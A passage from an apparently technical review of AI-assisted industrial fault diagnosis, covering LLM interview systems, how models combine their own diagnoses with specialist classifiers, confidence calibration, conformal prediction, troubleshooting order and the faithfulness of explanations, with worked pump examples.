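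SIA uses a language model in three roles. The first questions the user and proposes a diagnosis. The second keeps a weighted list of possible causes and updates the weights after each informative answer. The third looks for observations that would count against the leading cause, and the software records such an observation only if the user reports it. In Marozzo and Liò's example, a water pump sometimes fails to start, and the possible causes include the pressure switch and the motor's starting capacitor. SIA can ask whether the motor hums during a failed start. A hum makes a lack of power less likely, but it does not prove that the capacitor is faulty.

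The model can add a cause during the interview only if it quotes the answer that suggests the cause and gives that answer's position in the conversation. A control program checks the quotation. The interviewer's diagnosis stands unless another diagnosis is supported by a cited observation and passes a separate verification. The quotations come from the conversation, not from manuals, so the check can confirm what the user wrote but not whether it is true of the machine.

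Marozzo and Liò tested SIA on 100 solved cases from technical forums, covering electrical, hydraulic and mechanical faults. A language model played the user, with access to what the original poster had written before the solution appeared. In a separate call, the model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Naming the right component and failure earned 100, and finding only the right subsystem earned about 75, so the scores are not percentages of correct diagnoses.

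| Method | Average score (95% interval) | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.3 (59.3–75.0) | 0 |
| Up to five follow-up questions | 72.3 (64.7–79.5) | 5.0 |
| Reasoning with follow-up questions | 72.8 (66.8–79.8) | 3.7 |
| SIA | 79.2 (72.7–83.7) | 5.2 |

SIA's interval overlaps with that of the best alternative, and Marozzo and Liò call the differences descriptive. SIA still led by 6.2 and 7.7 points when they used two other language models for the investigation, which makes a chance result less likely, although the cases were the same. SIA would have scored 89.2 if it had always selected the best cause on its own list, so it often listed a better explanation than the one it selected. A technician could see this from the recorded list.

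Removing the final review of competing diagnoses lowered the score from 79.2 to 76.0. No experiment removed the quotation check alone, so its contribution is unclear.

Marozzo and Liò also added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to ten cases. SIA chose the suggested cause in two of them, and its average score fell from 80.0 to 76.0. Marozzo and Liò did not run this test on the other methods, so the result does not show that separating conjectures from observations made SIA harder to mislead.

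Ten technically trained people also tried the system on problems of their own. On a five-point scale, they gave SIA 4.6 for usefulness and 4.5 for trust, compared with 4.0 and 4.2 for reasoning with follow-up questions. They rated it lowest for time efficiency, at 3.0, compared with 4.8 for the direct answer. These ratings reflect the users' opinions and don't measure whether they found the right fault.

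Gemini 3.8 Flash conducted the investigation, simulated the user and graded the result, which further weakens the main evaluation. The reference solutions were taken from forum reports that nobody had independently verified. SIA also never requested a new physical test, whereas a technician beside a pump can take a measurement.

### Citing a specialist model

An assistant may also cite a specialist model's output. In Kim's test on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, described earlier, the specialist's diagnosis raised the language models' accuracy to 77.43%, still below the specialist's own 83.33%. The language models would have reached 92.76% if they had chosen correctly whenever either their own unaided diagnosis or the specialist's was right. This is an upper limit on what better choices between the two diagnoses could achieve, because always choosing correctly would require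 knowing the answers.

Suppose every answer in this test had ended with "Sources: process data, specialist model". The line would have been accurate each time, because the language model had received both. But it would have appeared equally in these four situations:

- The specialist was right, and the language model corrected its own mistake.
- The specialist was right, and the language model kept its own wrong diagnosis. This happened in 140 of 295 cases.
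- The specialist was wrong, and the language model kept its own correct diagnosis.
- The specialist was wrong, and the language model gave up its own correct diagnosis. This happened in 15 of 99 cases.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the specialist's corrections but kept only 25% of its own correct diagnoses when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the 15 available corrections and kept all 15 of its own correct diagnoses. A technician who saw "specialist model" listed as a source in an answer from Claude Opus 5.5 could easily assume the specialist supported the diagnosis, even when it had disagreed.

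Kim tried to improve the results by changing the instructions and the specialist:

| Version | Specialist alone | Combined | Corrections missed | Correct diagnoses given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 83.3% | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| Told to weigh both sources | 83.3% | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| Also shown its earlier diagnosis | 83.3% | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |
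| A different specialist | 84.0% | 78.2% | 116 of 272 | 10 of 72 |

With the new instructions, the language models kept more of their correct diagnoses but also rejected more of the specialist's corrections. Kim also tested four of the seven models with a setting that makes them reason for longer. This raised their unaided accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, but combined accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero.

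Results from bearing recordings were less clear. The combination was reliably better than the stronger source alone in one of 22 comparisons on two data sets, and reliably worse in three. The other 18 were inconclusive. In a small test with data from a real semiconductor etching machine, wrong advice overturned 6 of 23 correct diagnoses.

Better evidence helped in one setting. For some bearing recordings from Case Western Reserve University, Kim gave the models the expected fault frequencies, the signal strength at those frequencies and an explanation of which fault each indicates. Compared with a general summary of the signal, this reduced the rate at which wrong advice overturned correct diagnoses by about 25 percentage points on average. Regrouping the chemical plant's measurements by subsystem, without adding physical information, did not produce a similar reduction.

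The instructions may have contributed to the missed corrections because they described the specialist's diagnosis as prior information, not physical evidence. Kim acknowledges that this could have led the models to discount it. The models also received the specialist's result as a single short statement, without the fuller output a real tool might provide. The chemical-plant test covered six classes, and Kim did not test systems trained to combine the two sources.

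A screen can show these disagreements by displaying the two diagnoses separately, for example "Specialist: misalignment. Assistant: bearing defect." The technician can then ask why the assistant departed from the specialist and choose a check that distinguishes the two faults.

### An assistant on a Bosch production line

Maintenance staff have used Bosch's SuSi-RAG on one production line for more than eight months. They type a question into a chat window, and the system searches past incidents and repair instructions. One design requirement was that answers link to their source documents so that users can check the answers.

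The performance figures come from Bosch itself, where most of the paper's authors work. Zhang and colleagues report that 3.75% of 10,664 answers, or about 400, were confirmed to be wrong. They give the remaining 96.25% as an upper bound on accuracy. The true accuracy may be lower, because the error rate excludes any errors that nobody confirmed.

In a comparison before the deployment, SuSi-RAG retrieved the right document first for 96.2% of questions, compared with 61.5% for a system that searched by text similarity. Experts rated SuSi-RAG's answers at 84.1% and the other system's at 44.9%. The gap between SuSi-RAG's retrieval score and its answer rating is a reason to read an answer critically even when the link opens the right document. None of these figures measures how many sentences in the answers the linked documents support.

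## What a confidence level means

When a pump's screen shows "outer-race defect 70%", a technician could read the figure as the probability that the pump has a fault at all, that the fault is in the outer race, that the damage is serious, or that a new bearing will stop the vibration.

These probabilities can differ a lot. Suppose the chance that the pump has a fault is only 80%, because the vibration might come from a neighbouring machine. If a faulty pump has a 70% chance of an outer-race defect, the overall chance of that defect is 56%. If a new bearing stops the vibration in nine out of ten pumps with that defect, replacing the bearing has about a 50% chance of working. None of these figures indicates how large the defect is. The three lines on the screen add up to 100% and don't include a healthy pump, so the 70% shown there applies only if the pump has a fault.

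### Calculating the 70%

Bayes' rule combines two kinds of number. The prior is how common each fault is among vibrating pumps, before anyone looks at the recording. The likelihood is how often each fault produces a recording like this one. The rule multiplies the two for each fault and divides by the total:

P(fault | recording) = P(recording | fault) × P(fault) / sum of the same product over all faults

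| Fault | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing outer race | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Misalignment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 17% |
| Cavitation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 13% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.30 | 100% |

The priors have to add up to 1. The likelihoods happen to add up to 1 here too, but they don't need to, since each one assumes a different fault.

Misalignment had the highest prior, but after the recording a bearing fault was more likely. At a plant that has just replaced its pump bearings, the priors might be 0.1 for a bearing fault, 0.7 for misalignment and 0.2 for cavitation. The same recording would then give 39%, 39% and 22%. A technician who knows about the new bearings has good reason to distrust the 70% for a bearing fault, even if the software analysed the vibration perfectly.

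Counting the same evidence twice also distorts the result. If the software treats two accelerometers on the same housing as independent evidence, it multiplies by the likelihoods twice, and the confidence level for the bearing rises from 70% to 92% without any new information about the pump.

### Certainty factors and ranking scores

Some systems show numbers that look like probabilities but mean something else. MYCIN, the medical program described earlier, attached a certainty factor between −1 and 1 to each rule. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) explains that this number represents a change in belief, while a probability represents the belief itself.

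He relates it to the likelihood ratio λ, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

CF = (λ − 1)/λ if λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 if λ is below 1

For the bearing, λ is 5.4, so the certainty factor is 0.82. The pump's three faults compare as follows:

| Fault | Before the recording | After the recording | Certainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
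| Bearing outer race | 30% | 70% | 0.82 |
| Misalignment | 50% | 17% | −0.80 |
| Cavitation | 20% | 13% | −0.38 |

Misalignment is still more probable than cavitation, but it has the lower certainty factor because the recording counted more heavily against it. A technician who read the last column as a list of probabilities would wrongly conclude that cavitation is more probable.

When two rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN's method combines their factors as CF₁ + CF₂ − CF₁ × CF₂, so two rules with a factor of 0.6 each give 0.84. The formula is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. In Heckerman's example, radio, television and newspaper reports of a disaster all come from one source, but the method counts them as three separate confirmations.

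Fixed factors also cannot represent competition between causes. In another of Heckerman's examples, a car will not start, and the driver suspects a dead battery or an empty tank. If the radio is dead too, an empty tank becomes less likely, because a dead battery would explain both symptoms. A rule that links "will not start" to "tank empty" by a fixed number cannot make this adjustment. More fundamentally, the factors' original definition was inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them, according to *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985).

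Ranking scores also cause confusion. JustDiag's totals, described earlier, rank hypotheses and have no upper limit. Classifier scores are easier to mistake for probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) points out that most classifiers' scores rank cases correctly but are not accurate probabilities. From such a classifier, a score of 0.8 means only that the fault is more likely than in a case that scored 0.7.

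### Comparing stated confidence with results

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Technicians should find that about 70% of the diagnoses it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

Suppose a plant checks 200 alerts with a mean stated confidence of 85% and confirms 140 of them. The system was right 70% of the time, so it was overconfident by 15 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because 140 confirmations out of 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 63% to 76%. With 14 confirmations out of 20, the range would be about 48% to 85%, and the plant could not yet tell whether the system was overconfident.

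An overall average can hide errors that cancel out:

| Stated confidence | Alerts | Confirmed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 20 points too high |
| 50% | 100 | 70 | 20 points too low |

The mean stated confidence is 70%, and technicians confirmed 70% of the alerts, yet every individual figure was wrong by 20 points. Engineers therefore sort the diagnoses into groups, or bins, by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

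ECE = Σ (|Bₖ| / N) × |acc(Bₖ) − conf(Bₖ)|

Here |Bₖ| is the number of diagnoses in bin *k*, *N* is the total number of diagnoses, acc is the share that were correct and conf is the mean stated confidence. The ECE in the table is 0.20. For the 200 alerts at around 85%, the ECE is 0.15 if they all fall into one bin.

ECE depends on the number of bins. The engine study uses simulated data for a motor-driven valve on a space launcher. After one method of correction, its fault detector had an ECE of 0.008 with five bins and 0.033 with ten, for the same predictions. With five bins, the correction reduced the ECE from 0.041 to 0.008 but increased the largest gap in any single bin from 0.303 to 0.570. The low average error is little help to a technician whose alert falls into that bin.

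A well-calibrated system can still be uninformative. A program that assigns 70% confidence to every diagnosis and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but nobody can use its figures to decide which diagnoses to doubt.

### Correcting the figures with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's probabilities with a single number, *T*. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

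new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a *T* below 1 makes them more extreme. Engineers keep some cases with known faults out of the classifier's training data and choose the *T* that best fits those cases.

With *T* = 2, the pump's 70%, 17% and 13% become 52%, 25% and 23%. The bearing still ranks first, so the correction does not change which diagnosis the system gives or how often it is right. However, a single *T* cannot correct a classifier that is overconfident about bearings and underconfident about cavitation.

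In *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture*, Wu (2025) used temperature scaling on a system that diagnoses faults in rotating machinery, including bearing damage, misalignment and cavitation. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.188 to 0.041, while accuracy stayed at 95.7%.

Wu attributes the original error to overconfidence, but overconfidence can account for at most 4.3 of the 18.8 points, because the system was right 95.7% of the time and cannot state more than 100% confidence. Most of the error must have come from confidence figures that were too low. The paper also describes its data both as vibration signals from a real industrial environment and as a simulated data set, and the test portion is only about 210 samples. The result shows how the method can work, but it is weak evidence of what a plant should expect.

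### Different machines and different fault rates

Calibration applies to cases like those engineers used to measure it. The engine study shows that a confidence level can be badly wrong when the proportion of faulty machines changes. Its developers trained and calibrated the software on data in which 75% of the samples came from faulty valves, but only about 15% did in the final test.

| Task | ECE in development | ECE in the final test |
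|---|---|---|
| Is there a fault? | 0.04–0.05 | 0.44 |
| Which fault is it? | 0.01–0.02 | 0.02 |

These figures are for the classifiers before any correction. A correction fitted to the development data hardly helped with the first task, which still had an error of at least 0.40. When the researchers removed one type of valve movement, the share of faulty samples returned to its original level and the problem disappeared.

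The second task probably stayed calibrated because the three faults were equally common in both data sets. The software could therefore have been almost right about which fault a valve had but badly wrong about whether it had one. A screen showing a single confidence level for both would hide this difference.

If 75% of the development cases were faulty, then by Bayes' rule a stated confidence of 85% means that the evidence raised the odds of a fault from 3 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1, a factor of 1.9. Where only 15% of machines are faulty, the same evidence raises the probability of a fault from 15% to just 25%. Software can make this correction automatically, but it needs the new fault rate, which is difficult to estimate in practice, according to the study.

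The readings may also change, for example when a pump runs at a different load or a technician moves the sensor. *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026) therefore measures ECE as well as accuracy while a machine switches between three operating conditions. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes a correction for changes in the inputs and reports lower calibration errors in simulations. Such a correction would not necessarily work if the fault rate changed.

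### Faults the system has never seen

Temperature scaling cannot help if the real fault, such as a loose foundation bolt, is not among the three candidates on the screen. A system needs to be able to report "unknown fault" in such cases.

*Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) describes one way to do so. The software measures how far a recording is from the typical recordings of each known class. It reports an unknown fault in either of two situations:

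- The nearest class is not much closer than the second nearest. The limit is a ratio of 0.3.
- The recording is more than three standard deviations from the nearest class.

Suppose a recording is 2 units from "outer race" and 10 units from "inner race". The ratio is 0.2, so the software accepts "outer race" if the recording also passes the second test. A bearing with damage to both races might be 5 units from one class and 6 from the other. The ratio is then 0.83, so the software reports an unknown fault. The researchers used such combined faults as the unknown class in their tests.

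*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) notes that mistaking a known condition for an unknown fault gives operators extra work, while mistaking an unknown fault for a known condition can lead to wrong decisions. The second mistake is hardest to prevent when the new fault resembles a known one. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) found this in image and other classifiers that measure their own uncertainty. A high detection rate may therefore reflect an easy test. The engine software detected every unknown fault in its test, but the researchers had created those faults by shifting and distorting existing signals. They warn that real unknown faults may look more like the known ones.

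### When technicians check only some of the alerts

To find the 15-point gap in the earlier example, somebody had to check all 200 alerts. Suppose technicians opened only the 120 machines with the clearest symptoms and found the predicted fault in 108. The system would appear to be right 90% of the time, and its stated confidence of 85% would look slightly low. If 32 of the other 80 machines also had the predicted fault, the true rate across all 200 would still be 70%.

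Counting the unopened machines as false alarms would produce the opposite error, because 108 out of 200 is only 54%. The plant can get a better estimate by also checking a random sample of the alerts that technicians would normally ignore. It should exclude jobs recorded only as "bearing replaced".

### Sets of possible faults

Conformal prediction gives the technician a list of faults instead of a single diagnosis, and makes the list long enough that it usually contains the actual fault. The method works with any existing classifier. According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, and interest has grown rapidly over the past decade or so.

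Suppose the plant has 99 past cases with confirmed faults, none of which it used for training, and wants lists that contain the true fault at least 90% of the time.

1. For each case, the software calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true fault. A high score means that the classifier considered the true fault unlikely.
2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose this 90th smallest score is 0.85.
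3. For the new pump, it keeps every fault with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

| Fault | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing outer race | 70% | 0.30 | Yes |
| Misalignment | 17% | 0.83 | Yes |
| Cavitation | 13% | 0.87 | No |

The threshold works because adding the new case to the other 99 gives 100 scores to rank. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, the score of its true fault is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are not calibrated.

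Statisticians call the required condition exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases does not affect their joint probability. A new type of pump breaks this condition. Selecting only past cases with obvious faults can also break it, as can using repeated readings from the same machine. The engine study set a limit that should have accepted 99% of familiar samples, but the paper notes that the guarantee did not strictly apply because the samples were overlapping pieces of the same recordings. Under the strictest rule, where one unusual sample was enough to flag a run as unknown, the software flagged 9 of 60 runs with a known combination of faults.

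Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over many pumps and many selections of past cases. With any one selection of 99 cases, the long-run rate will usually be between about 83% and 95%. The average can also hide poor results for some groups of pumps. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) warns that sets can reach 90% overall by covering only the straightforward cases. If nine out of ten pumps have easy faults, the software could be right about all of those and wrong about every difficult one. The guarantee therefore does not mean that this pump has a 90% chance of either a bearing defect or misalignment, and the classifier's own figures for those two add up to 87%.

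In *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five neural networks on bearing recordings from one test rig and tested them on another. The networks were right only 24% to 36% of the time, while guessing among the four possible conditions would be right 25% of the time. The prediction sets still reached their 90% target, but they contained 3.0 to 3.8 of the four conditions on average. A technician would learn almost nothing from such a list except that the classifier was unsure. Mei and colleagues also took the calibration cases from the rig used for testing, so a plant would need confirmed faults from its new machines to get the same result.

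Mei and colleagues' decision rule does not support their further claim that the method limits false alarms to the chosen error rate. The rule labels a machine "faulty" whenever the set contains a fault, even if the set also contains "normal". With sets of three or four conditions, nearly every healthy machine would trigger an alarm. The guarantee covers only whether the set contains the true condition, so a rule for acting on the set needs to be tested separately.

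### Which check to do first

A technician may do better to start with an unlikely fault if it is quick to check. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (1995) starts from the observation that people usually want to repair a device, and that finding the most likely cause is only a means to that. It looks for the sequence of checks and repairs with the lowest expected cost. *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives a simple rule for the order, which is to divide each fault's probability by the cost of dealing with it and start with the highest result.

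The reason is easiest to see with two checks. Starting with check 1 has an expected cost of C₁ + (1 − p₁)C₂, because the technician needs check 2 only if check 1 finds nothing. Starting with check 2 has an expected cost of C₂ + (1 − p₂)C₁. Starting with check 1 is therefore cheaper when p₁/C₁ is greater than p₂/C₂. The cost of the repair does not affect the order, since the faulty part needs repair either way.

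Suppose the checks on the pump take 60, 20 and 5 minutes:

| Fault | Probability | Time to check | Probability per minute | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavitation | 13% | 5 minutes | 2.7% | 1 |
| Bearing outer race | 70% | 60 minutes | 1.2% | 2 |
| Misalignment | 17% | 20 minutes | 0.8% | 3 |

The technician checks the least likely fault first. In this order, the checks take 60.3 minutes on average, compared with 66.7 minutes if the technician starts with the most likely fault and works down.

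The order of the work depends on calibration. Temperature scaling gives probabilities of 52%, 25% and 23%. The faults keep the same ranking by probability, but misalignment moves ahead of the bearing in the order of work because 25% divided by 20 minutes is more than 52% divided by 60 minutes.

Heckerman and colleagues list three assumptions under which the rule gives the best order:

- **Exactly one component is faulty.** The pump may have both a damaged bearing and misaligned shafts.
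- **The costs are independent.** If both the alignment check and the bearing check require the technician to remove the coupling guard, whichever comes second takes less time.
- **There are no other observations along the way.** After each repair, the technician learns only whether the machine works. In practice, a technician who opens the pump may notice something that changes all the probabilities.

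The calculation for the pump also assumes that each check always gives the right answer, and that the technician checks a part before repairing it. A technician who trusted the list of three faults completely could check for cavitation and misalignment and, after finding neither, replace the bearing without inspecting it. The checks would then take only 22 minutes on average, but the technician would also replace the bearing when the actual fault was a loose foundation bolt.

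For more realistic cases, the researchers recalculate the probabilities after each step and consider whether one further observation would save more than it costs. A full analysis quickly becomes impractical. Five components and three possible observations produce nearly 340,000 outcomes. The method can also recommend calling in someone certain to solve the problem. For the pump, calling a specialist who could always identify the fault should be the first step if the visit costs the equivalent of less than 37.5 minutes. Heckerman and colleagues applied the approach to printers, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines.

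The conformal set left out cavitation, while the troubleshooting rule puts it first. These results are compatible because the set does not account for the time or danger involved in a check. Cavitation still has a 13% probability, so its absence from the set does not rule it out. A technician who checked only the faults in the set would skip a five-minute test for cavitation and, in about one case in eight, would still not have found the fault after 80 minutes. Besides time, the choice of checks should take into account the danger of working beside a running pump with a failing bearing.

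### How confident is a language model?

A language-model assistant can produce a confidence level in three ways. Suppose it diagnoses an outer-race defect in the pump:

| Method | How the software gets the figure | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | It asks the model for a probability | 90% |
| Token probability | It reads how probable the model made each word or part of a word in the answer | 76% |
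| Agreement between samples | It asks the same question ten times and counts the matching answers | 70% |

The 76% is the geometric mean of three token probabilities, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, which is the cube root of their product. This figure depends partly on wording. If the model could equally well have written "damaged outer ring", the probability of "outer-race defect" is lower, although the diagnosis is the same.

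Stated confidence is often too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, when asked only for a percentage, state a confidence close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A measure based on token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better. *Position* (2026) adds that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good answers.

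But the comparison depends heavily on how researchers make it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. It kept each answer fixed and calculated that answer's token probability in three contexts. Two contained the question without further instructions and gave similar results, so the table shows only one of them, the "bare question". The third contained the full instructions that had produced the answer.

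| Measure | Stated confidence | Token probability after the bare question | Token probability after the full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| Chance that a correct answer scores above a wrong one | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did after the bare question, but worse after the full instructions. Changing the prompt also changed which method had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The average ECE for token probability was almost the same after both prompts, even though the mean probability was usually too low after the bare question, at 0.149, and always too high after the full instructions, at 0.732.

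Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate. The models' stated confidence was barely different for correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and it tended to be higher for a model's own mistakes. If an assistant has proposed a bearing defect, asking it "how sure are you?" is therefore a poor test of the diagnosis.

Agreement between samples has a different weakness, because a model can make the same mistake every time. If all ten samples use the manual for the nine-ball pump, they may all give the wrong knock rate for pump 4871. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work that compared answers from different models because they often make different mistakes. The models would still agree on the wrong rate if they all read the nine-ball manual.

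Wu uses the share of matching answers as the language model's confidence and describes it as more reliable than the confidence the model states, but doesn't test the two against each other. In two of the paper's three examples, the model's written report gives a confidence of 85% and the final calibrated figure is also 85.0%, so it is unclear how much counting matching answers or calibrating the result changed the figure.

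Researchers can combine repeated sampling with the model's stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took several answers to each question, usually four, chose the most common one and averaged the confidence the model stated for it. The ECE was 0.176 on questions like those used for training and 0.305 on unfamiliar ones. Additional training for calibration reduced these errors to 0.097 and 0.182. The error on unfamiliar questions was still nearly twice as large, which is a concern for maintenance because technicians are likely to ask for help with unusual machines.

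Of these experiments, only Wu's involved machine faults, and Kim and Kang's largest model had 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. So the experiments do not establish how well a current commercial assistant is calibrated on pumps. A plant can find out by recording the assistant's confidence figures and comparing them with confirmed faults. It should repeat the comparison whenever the supplier changes the model or its instructions, because either change can alter the figures.

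### A 22% risk of a more serious fault

Samsara, a fleet-management software company, demonstrated how such a figure can guide a decision. *Samsara aims to take guesswork out of maintenance decisions* describes the launch of the company's Maintenance Insights tool. In the demonstration, a truck with a Detroit DD13 engine had a fault code for an exhaust pressure sensor. The software estimated that an immediate repair would cost $100 to $800. It also estimated a 22% probability that the problem would become a more serious fault within roughly 500 miles, which would raise the cost to about $2,800. It recommended letting the driver finish the route.

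The recommendation makes sense only for a short distance. Over the full 500 miles, waiting adds about $440 to $590 on average, which is 22% of the difference between the two repair costs. If the driver has 100 miles left and the risk is spread evenly over the distance, the risk falls to about 5% and the expected extra cost to about $100 to $130. Turning the truck round could easily cost more than that.

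The calculation depends on the 22% being accurate. The company's chief executive said that it had observed more than 107,000 engines of this type, but the reference class, the group of past cases behind the estimate, should include only trucks that had this fault code and kept driving without a repair. That group is much smaller. If there were 400 of these trucks and 88 developed the more serious fault, the true risk would probably lie between 18% and 26%. If there were 50 and 11 did, it could be anywhere from 13% to 35%. Even with a large group, the estimate would be too low for a truck with bad symptoms if fleets had repaired the trucks with the worst symptoms immediately and kept driving only the others.

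The fleet manager also needs to know what counts as "more serious". In the demonstration, the next stage was another fault code, which is easier to count than physical damage but may not always require the $2,800 repair.

The launch report gives no validation results. To validate the figure, Samsara would have to find trucks outside the original data that the software gave a risk of about 22%, and count how many developed the more serious fault within 500 miles without a repair. It would also need to show the result separately for this engine and fault code, because a tool can be accurate on average across millions of vehicles and still be wrong about exhaust pressure sensors.

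## Faithful explanations and convincing ones

A technician who sees an accurate confidence level still does not know why the software diagnosed a bearing fault. Suppose the pump's screen also displays a reason: "The recording contains 94 knocks a second, which fits an outer-race defect." Anyone who knows bearings would find this sensible, but the classifier may have reached its diagnosis in another way.

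*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. Researchers often confuse the two. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a reason for it. A convincing but unfaithful reason may be the worst case, because the judge will take it for the model's actual reasoning.

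### Right and wrong diagnoses, good and bad reasons

Neither property determines whether the diagnosis is correct. Suppose the plant trains a new classifier on vibration and motor current. In the training recordings, the pumps with damaged bearings happened to run at full load and the healthy ones at half load. Motor current rises with load, so the classifier can label almost every recording correctly from the current alone. Pump 4871 runs at full load and has a pitted outer race. The classifier correctly diagnoses an outer-race defect, but it would have given the same diagnosis with a new bearing.

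The table compares this classifier with another that responds to knocks:

| Outer race | What the classifier relied on | Reason on the screen | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitted | 94 knocks a second | 94 knocks a second | Yes | Yes |
| Pitted | High motor load | High motor load | Yes | No |
| Pitted | High motor load | 94 knocks a second | No | Yes |
| Pitted | 94 knocks a second | Flow reading | No | No |
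| Sound | 94 knocks a second from a neighbouring pump | 94 knocks a second | Yes | Yes |
| Sound | High motor load | High motor load | Yes | No |
| Sound | High motor load | Normal wear for the bearing's age | No | Yes |
| Sound | 94 knocks a second from a neighbouring pump | Flow reading | No | No |

If the screen shows that the diagnosis relied on motor load, the technician will wonder what load has to do with a pitted race. That doubt is useful even when the bearing does need replacing, because it can help an engineer find the flaw in the classifier.

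If the screen describes knocks while the classifier relies on load, nobody at the pump is likely to notice. Suppose a separate program counts the knocks and stores the count in an evidence record, which a language model turns into a report. Every sentence in the report matches the record and is true of the pump, but the report still gives a false impression of how the classifier reached its diagnosis.

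DENet, the system by Chen and colleagues, could have a similar gap because it calculates the fault class and the predicted frequency as separate outputs. A predicted frequency that agrees with the bearing formula is useful evidence, but it does not show that the fault class depended on that frequency.

The motor-load classifier is invented, but bearing research has a similar real case. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, warn that a model can memorise the quirks of an individual bearing along with its fault label. It will then do well on a test that contains other recordings of the same bearing. When earlier researchers split the data differently to prevent this, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60%.

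Part of that fall could have come from training on fewer bearings. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept each trained model fixed and changed only the test recordings, comparing bearings used in training with new ones. They attribute the remaining drop to the overlap between training and test data. They also cite a review of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024, only six of which divided the data rigorously. A network can diagnose thousands of test recordings correctly for reasons that would be useless on a new machine.

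People cannot detect such a problem by judging whether an explanation sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. For example, a screen might highlight random but sensible-looking sensors when the diagnosis is correct, and random irrelevant ones when it is wrong. Technicians would learn to distrust the odd-looking explanations and would make fewer mistakes, even though none of the explanations reflected how the classifier reached its diagnosis. Researchers have to change the model or its inputs to test faithfulness.

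### Removing the inputs that supposedly mattered

If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should change the output a lot, and removing the lowest-ranked ones should change it little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when researchers remove the top-ranked inputs. Sufficiency is the drop when they keep only those inputs, so a smaller value is better.

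Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, use a test that removes inputs in both orders. Suppose an explanation ranks four inputs to a pump classifier, with vibration near 94 Hz first, and the original score for a bearing defect is 0.70:

| Number of inputs removed | Score, most important removed first | Score, least important removed first |
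|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the top-ranked input, comprehensiveness is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Removing the other three leaves a score of 0.55, so sufficiency is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. The degradation score averages the gap between the two columns over all *m* steps:

DS = (1/m) × Σ (score with least important removed first − score with most important removed first)

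Here the score is (0.30 + 0.35 + 0.30 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1. A score near zero means the ranking does no better than an arbitrary one, and a negative score means the inputs at the bottom of the list mattered more.

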